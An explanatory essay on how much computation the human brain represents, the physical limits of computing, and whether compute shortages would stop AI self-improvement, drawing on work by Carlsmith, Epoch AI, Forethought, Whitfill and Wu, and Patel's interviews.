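A mathematical limit keeps machines at the human level only if people have already reached it. They have in very simple tasks such as noughts and crosses, which any careful adult can play perfectly, so no machine can play it better. Yampolskiy notes that researchers have also solved checkers, so no one can improve on the best known play. But a machine already plays checkers at that limit, which is well above what most people can manage.

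Nobody knows the limits of intelligence in science, engineering or law. Walsh saw no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to those limits, but also little reason to suppose it is far below them. Neither the halting problem nor NP-hardness settles this, because both apply to brains as much as to computers. How well a machine can do on problems that are hard but not impossible depends on how good its methods are and how much computation it can do.

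## How much computing power does a brain represent, and how much does physics allow?

A brain weighing about 1.4 kilograms does all the computation that human intelligence needs, so researchers have used it to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match people. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

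He looked for a speed, in FLOP per second, at which a computer with the right software could perform any mental task people can. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need fewer.

### Estimating the brain's speed

One method counts the signals that brain cells send to one another. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, which connect at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ junctions called *synapses*. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse to its synapses, and each pulse makes the cell on the other side slightly more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's summary of his work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), puts the average rate at between 0.1 and 1 pulse per neuron per second. The number of pulses that reach synapses each second is then between

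10¹⁴ × 0.1 = 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ × 1 = 10¹⁵

In the simplest model, each arriving pulse takes one FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to a running total. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per pulse in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. By his estimate, working out whether each neuron fires takes a similar amount, and learning probably does too.

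Another method scales up from a task that computers can already do. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per photograph. People can recognize about ten images a second, which would take the network 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith guesses that a network as good as people would need 100 times more, or 10¹² FLOP per second. He also guesses that this task occupies between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain. He calls these guesses "very made-up", and other reasonable ones widen the range considerably.

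| Starting point | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| The retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| The retina, as recent neural networks model it | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| The brain's signal traffic, compared with that of supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

A third method uses the brain's energy supply of about 20 watts. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

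k × T × ln 2

joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³. In a warm room, at 300 kelvins, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts therefore allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Ordinary computers erase several bits in every operation, so Carlsmith puts the limit at about 10²¹ FLOP per second for 8-bit numbers, or 10¹⁹ with today's circuits for multiplying.

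This is not a strict limit on what the brain can do. In theory, a computer can do very long calculations while erasing hardly anything, if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. The brain may also work in ways that don't resemble a computer's arithmetic. Carlsmith still thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more computing power than these limits suggest, partly because the other methods mostly give lower numbers.

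Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He does not seem to have published a revised range since 2020.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the spread in the estimates comes from multiplying uncertainties. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of 10, the firing rate by another factor of 10, and the work per pulse by a factor of 100, which together make a factor of 10,000.

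Nobody knows which biological details a model of the brain needs to include. One research team trained a neural network to imitate a single neuron closely, and a whole brain modelled that way might need 10²¹ FLOP per second. But neurons are noisy and many may do overlapping work, so modelling each one separately could be wasteful. Experimenters cannot yet settle this because they can't record all of a neuron's inputs along with its output in a living brain.

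Better measurements might not be enough either. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and change every part of the chip, but the methods failed to give a meaningful account of how it processes information. Without such an account of the brain, experts start from different assumptions. Some begin with a simple model and ask for evidence that it leaves out something important, while others begin with the brain's full biological complexity and ask for evidence that any of it can be ignored.

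### A lifetime of learning and a training run

Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 500 times as much. Across Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the brain, that ratio could be anywhere from about 50,000 down to 5.

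Most AI companies keep these figures secret, but Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these include models that set new performance records. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the company said only "most". By Carlsmith's central figure, 10²⁶ FLOP is about 100 lifetimes of human brain computation, so at least some leading models have needed no more than that.

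The gap in experience between models and people is much larger than the gap in calculation. Suppose a model with half a trillion parameters is trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. By the rule of thumb 6 × N × D, it trains on about 33 trillion words. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 30 years encounters about 330 million. The model does 100 times as much calculation as the person's brain but trains on 100,000 times as many words, so the brain does about 1,000 times as much calculation per word. Much of the brain's calculation goes into seeing and moving, and people learn from those too. Still, the comparison suggests that people's main advantage is needing little experience rather than little calculation.

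However, people and models do not learn the same things. A large language model learns some law, medicine and chemistry and dozens of languages, which together are more than anyone could learn in 30 years. Developers can also copy a trained model, whereas every child has to start from the beginning. A model that needed a vast amount of training may also learn quickly afterwards, as GPT-6 Astra did on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

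People look like less efficient learners if we count the help their brains had from evolution. Animals with nervous systems have been competing for more than 500 million years, and their brains together must have done far more computation than any training run.

But evolution can pass on only what fits in the genes. The human genome has about three billion letters of DNA, which can hold at most six billion bits, or less than one bit for every 10,000 synapses. Genes therefore can't specify the strength of each connection, and most of what an adult knows must come from experience. Genes can specify a very good design for a learner, along with instincts and drives. As the experiments with simple rules showed, a short description can also hold the results of a great deal of computation.

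Like evolution, AI developers have searched for good designs, and the computation figure for a single training run leaves out the experiments that led to it. It seems fairer to compare a training run with a lifetime, and evolution with the whole history of AI research. This still omits some inherited knowledge, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to produce that knowledge.

### Energy

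The brain uses far less power, at 20 watts, than an AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the world's largest such centre. In September 2026 the group estimated the power of the centre's computing equipment at 946 megawatts, enough for about 47 million brains. At that power, Colossus 2 would use about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 20 seconds, as much as a brain uses in 30 years.

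The data centre does far more calculation than one brain, so this comparison doesn't show that brains are 47 million times more efficient. Epoch AI puts another giant site, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, at about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, with computing power equal to roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 can do almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. That is about twice Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. The whole site can do about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, using as much power as 55 million brains.

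| If a brain does this many FLOP per second | New Carlisle calculates as much as | For the same energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 140 million brains | The chips do 2.5 times more |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.4 million brains | Brains do 40 times more |
| 10¹⁷ | 14,000 brains | Brains do 4,000 times more |

These are the chips' maximum speeds, which they rarely sustain in practice. So on most estimates the brain is more efficient, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

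The brain's efficiency also gives people only limited protection from competition with machines. A machine that needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain would use 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than almost any skilled worker earns. Power is a bigger concern for anyone who wants to run millions of such machines. Companies are trying to expand, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months.

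### What physics allows

Landauer's limit leaves a lot of room for better chips. New Carlisle uses about 8 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation at full speed. Even circuits that erase as many bits as today's would need only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules at Landauer's limit, 400,000 times less. A 20-watt computer at that limit could do 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, 10,000 times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, which uses the same power.

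Other limits concern speed and apply however much energy is available from outside. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) describes one that Hans Bremermann derived in 1962 for any isolated physical system. According to relativity, a mass m contains energy mc², where c is the speed of light. Quantum theory limits how fast a system with a given amount of energy can change. Together they give a maximum of

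c² / h ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second

for each kilogram, where h is Planck's constant.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a figure four times higher, about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. He used a later theorem about how quickly a quantum system can move from one distinguishable state to another. His figure is for an imaginary "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram, fills one litre and stores about 10³¹ bits.

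No one could build this laptop. It would have to convert its entire mass into energy and compute with it, using about as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb releases, at a temperature of around a billion degrees. Lloyd's number is only an upper limit on how fast a kilogram of matter can compute. It is about 5 × 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's central figure for a brain, so a machine 10¹⁸ times slower than the limit would still be about 5 × 10¹⁷ times as fast as a brain.

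Signal delays would limit real machines long before that. Even in the ultimate laptop, each bit could flip billions of times while light crossed from one side to the other, so distant parts would have to work mostly on their own. Lloyd notes that compressing the computer would help, until it became a black hole. In an ordinary data centre 300 metres long, a signal takes at least a millionth of a second to get across, enough time for a processor running at two billion cycles a second to complete 2,000 cycles.

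This problem is much worse for brains. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, so they take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light in an optical fibre covers about 300 kilometres in that time. A machine the size of a small country could therefore send a signal from one end to the other as quickly as a brain does.

Heat is the other practical limit. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which has to escape through its surface. A machine with twice the length, width and height, packed just as densely, produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface. Engineers can pump coolant between the parts or spread them out, but spreading them out makes signals travel further. Brains also have to shed heat through a limited surface, and a baby's skull has to be small enough to fit through the birth canal.

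In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy accepts that physics sets an upper limit on intelligence but thinks we are obviously far from it. He expects software to be the bigger obstacle.

### Why operations are not enough

Speed is little help without the right program, as the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at a million FLOP per second for each neuron, the highest figure in Carlsmith's main range, simulating them all would take only 3 × 10⁸ FLOP per second, which a cheap phone can manage. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had made a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, because researchers didn't know exactly what to compute.

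A computer also has to store information and move it to where it does the calculation. Eugene Izhikevich found in his brain simulation that the strengths of all the synapses would fill 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the brain's wiring at every step. An H100 chip typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the synapse strengths would take 125,000 chips, even though one may be fast enough to match a brain. The same bottleneck affects trained models. Bogaart and colleagues point out that hardware's performance at running them can improve by much more than its speed in FLOP per second does.

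A model's capability also depends on what it is trained to do. Radar Digital compares three versions of Claude Sonnet that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. After reinforcement learning, they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measured text prediction on different data, so the second comparison is rough.

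For some problems, even the fastest possible computer would be useless without a good method. If Lloyd's laptop drew up the school timetable by testing every combination, one per operation, it could handle only about 193 yes-or-no decisions in a year, while existing planning software handles millions.

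## Will a shortage of computing power stop AI from improving itself?

A shortage of computing power could slow AI's self-improvement, but estimates of how much range from hardly at all to almost completely. The statistician I. J. Good described such self-improvement in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that it "could design even better machines", and so on, resulting in an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes the passage and works out the mathematics behind it.

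Good's argument assumes, without saying so, that each improvement helps enough with the next to outweigh any increase in difficulty, and that a designer needs only intelligence. AI researchers also need compute, because they rarely know whether an idea will work until they train a model and measure the result. A million brilliant AI researchers sharing one company's chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

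The current dispute is about a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input to production can replace another. Applied to AI research, it is

research output = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, and L is cognitive labour, which people or AI systems can supply. Research output is the pace at which algorithms improve. α sets the relative importance of the two inputs, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually report ρ as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

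Suppose α is 0.5 and K and L both start at 1. If ρ is −1, the formula works like a project with six months of thinking followed by six months of experiments. Unlimited AI labour could cut the thinking time to nothing, but the experiments would still take six months, so research could at most double in speed.

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so output approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). When ρ = 0, the formula becomes √K × √L, which has no ceiling. When ρ is positive, labour replaces compute even more easily.

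| ρ | σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

Small differences in ρ have little effect at first but a very large effect as labour increases. With 100 times the labour, research goes 6 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 10 times as fast if ρ is 0. With a million times the labour, the figures are 24 and 1,000.

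### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

θ × A^φ × (research output)^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ measures whether progress gets easier or harder as algorithms improve, and λ accounts for duplicated effort when many researchers work at once. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, compute puts a ceiling on research output, so an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. But if φ exceeds 1, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

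One estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other, is based on prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade, and companies responded by using far more compute per employee, as expected if the two are good substitutes. The resulting σ of 2.58 means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, a compute shortage would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

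Whitfill and Wu got the opposite answer when they counted experiments instead of raw compute. Suppose a calculation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become a hundred times bigger. An experiment at 1 percent of the largest size then costs ten times more than before. If researchers need experiments near that size, their work has become more expensive even though compute has become cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

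Neither estimate is reliable. There were only 27 observations, and no company publishes how much compute it spends on research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments each company could run, which is the quantity the second version is meant to study. They acknowledge that their estimate for experiments could therefore be "badly wrong".

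### Are factories a good guide to AI research?

Epoch AI argued for a bottleneck by comparing AI research with other industries. It cited an estimate by Oberfield and Raval that σ is 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research is similar, Epoch AI said, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research itself.

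In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, run from −1.2 to −0.15 for other industries. Values in that range would limit AI progress to between about 2 and 100 times its present pace, but he gives several reasons to expect a looser limit in AI research.

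Estimates of how easily labour can replace capital come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times.

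Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones suggests this is because companies eventually invent ways of working that suit the new mix of inputs. That takes people years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

Davidson's best argument is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of compute. If such experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

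The history of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives this view some support. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If he is right, the lack of an idea, rather than a shortage of chips, held the field back during those two years.

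But the largest training runs were growing throughout that decade, and some new methods help only at large scale. A later essay from Forethought considers the possibility that algorithms would improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, and concedes that this "could very plausibly block" a software explosion. This objection is better than the comparison with factories because it is based on how AI research works.

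Davidson's remaining arguments rest more on judgement. After asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour, he thinks a ceiling below 10 times the present pace is implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. Researchers could, for example, design smaller experiments and stop failing ones early. He also describes an extreme case in which unlimited AI workers do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. He accepts that this is impractical, and because the workers themselves run on chips, it would use more compute than the experiment.

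Overall, he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and he puts the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 percent. He defines a software explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute counts both hardware and the efficiency of algorithms.

### What the first speed-ups show

AI has already begun to speed up AI research. Patel cites the evaluation organization METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic in 2026. METR concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes similarly rapid growth in OpenAI researchers' reliance on AI.

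Doubling research output with fixed compute would take 4 times the labour if ρ is 0, 4.5 times if ρ is −0.2, and 5.2 times if ρ is −0.4. Nobody can measure research labour accurately enough to tell these apart, so a doubling is too small to settle the argument about ρ.

Anthropic's compute was not fixed either. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The models that Epoch AI tested also did poorly at finding new methods, which is a different skill from working faster on well-defined tasks.

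### How explosive could the growth be?

Many models of self-improvement assume that an AI's ability, A, grows at the rate

k × A^r

If r is 1, the growth is exponential, like compound interest. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, with r = 2, k = 1 and a starting ability of 1, A is 2 after half a year, 10 after nine-tenths of a year and infinite after one year. Nobody expects ability to become infinite, but the curve might describe its growth well until it neared some limit.

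Forethought argues that the formula leaves out an important factor, the time each step of improvement takes. An AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work on the next one. Forethought calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of steps can happen before any given date, so ability stays finite however large each step is.

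In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff showed that computer speed could double infinitely many times in a finite period if there were no minimum time for each doubling. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

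Suppose each generation of AI is twice as able as the last. The first takes 12 months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, but never less than a month. Ability is 32 times its starting level after two years and about 131,000 times after three. Without the one-month minimum, ability would become infinite at two years. With it, ability still doubles every month from then on.

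The available chips affect the minimum time needed for a training run of a given size. AI could shorten training with more efficient methods, but Forethought expects such savings to run out. It describes a plausible path in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the work, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off.

Measurements made during the process would not be enough to predict how it will end. If monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and the pattern continued, ability would still be finite on every date, even though the curve might look as if it were heading for infinity. In many of these models, A measures how efficiently an AI uses compute, not how intelligent it is. An explosion in efficiency would therefore produce a huge number of AI workers, but each might be no cleverer than before.

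### Could data run out instead?

Training also needs data. Forethought's essay on data argues that a shortage would slow an intelligence explosion, but that progress would still accelerate. Developers now improve their training data mainly by using human expertise, for example by filtering text or paying professionals to demonstrate their work. An AI that has surpassed those professionals would have to create better examples itself, which is harder.

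AI systems learned today's research methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs. When they invent a new method, they won't have such material to learn from, and they still need far more examples than people do. They might match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind on the ones they had just invented.

The essay replies that these handicaps apply equally at every stage. If the step from human level to somewhat above it would have taken four months and the step from there to superintelligence one month, a handicap that adds 50 percent to each makes them six months and six weeks, so the second step is still faster. This argument works only if the handicap is the same each time, which nobody has measured. The handicap could grow if each new method is further from anything people have written about.

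Data may also account for much of what researchers have called progress in algorithms. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) reports that he and Jerry Han studied improvements in the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026, and found that better data explained more of the gains than better network designs did. Patel finds this encouraging because the main improvements came from better filtering and artificial data, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in other subjects. Forethought sees it as a reason for caution because filtering cannot raise data above the best human level.

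### The growing supply of compute

A software explosion would happen on fixed hardware, but the actual supply of computing power is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

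The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares this growth with a 2.6-fold increase in calculations on 8-bit numbers. Agents also depend on memory and on the connections between chips. In the formula for research, the labour that agents supply can therefore grow faster than the compute for experiments.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing power produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. But a chip running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, and AI companies also need chips to serve customers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

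Factories limit how quickly the supply of computing power can grow. Li and Bye say the current bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and that its customers were still asking for more.

The chips also need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, one supplier, shipped chips in the third quarter of 2026 with as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s. If they used as much electricity per unit of computing power as the New Carlisle data centre, they would need about 3.1 gigawatts, nearly three times that site's capacity. Newer chips may need less, but at this pace, this supplier's chips alone would need a comparable amount of additional power every quarter.

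Money may become the tightest limit. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the world's output of computing power. Leading companies can sustain this growth for a while by taking a larger share of that output, since most AI compute probably doesn't go to them now. Epoch AI argues that the whole industry would then have to expand faster, although its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

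### Are chips about to stop improving?

In December 2025 the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued in an essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, that the hardware gains behind AI were nearly over. In his view, graphics chips reached their best basic performance for the money around 2018, and later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as the use of shorter numbers. A chip can do roughly twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and can gain again by going down to 4 bits. After that, only two more halvings are possible, because the second leaves each number with a single bit.

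Another computer scientist, Dan Fu, replied that developers use existing chips well below their full speed, so better software could get much more out of them. Sales figures from 2026 also don't show an end to hardware gains. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more chips in the third quarter than in the second, but their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful.

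One year of growth in computing power is not enough to refute a forecast about later years. Physics allows computers far more efficient than today's, but silicon chips might stop improving long before they reach the physical limit. Companies could still add computing power by building more of the same chips, but each doubling would cost about twice as much as the last, and progress would depend more on whether AI can improve its own software.

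### Two forecasts

On November 13, 2026, Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind about how fast AI will progress. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel argues that the skills that made AI successful in mathematics are worth more in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while AI companies mainly want methods that work. Progress is also easy to measure, for instance by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This is a good answer to the worry that AI research has no clear test of success, but it doesn't address the computing power each test needs, which is much more than checking a proof takes.

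Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) questioned Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil said they disagreed mainly about how likely a software explosion is, which he described as perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years, and Kokotajlo thought it more than 50 percent likely.

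Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal pace. With fixed compute and α at 0.5, the formula implies that this would take 400 times the labour if ρ is 0 and about 108,000 times if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is −0.4, no amount of labour would be enough. To get 108,000 times the labour, a company with 1,000 researchers would need the equivalent of 108 million. That is within the range that Li and Bye expect two years of the world's chip production to support, but it would leave few of those chips for experiments. More efficient or more capable AI researchers would need fewer chips, but a software explosion would have to produce those researchers.

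Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he thinks it is about as likely to come before then as after. His forecast has probably moved closer too, since Patel's earlier interview with him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu opened with a chapter called "AGI will take another 3 decades".

The argument about compute is mainly about speed. Even if ρ is well below zero, a given amount of compute limits only the pace of research, and doubling the compute doubles that limit. A shortage would keep machines below the human level only if progress stopped before they reached it. That could happen if companies could no longer afford more compute, or if current learning methods had a limit that more compute couldn't overcome. Erdil doubts that an explosion is close, but his median estimate is still that machines will be able to do all human work within about 14 years.
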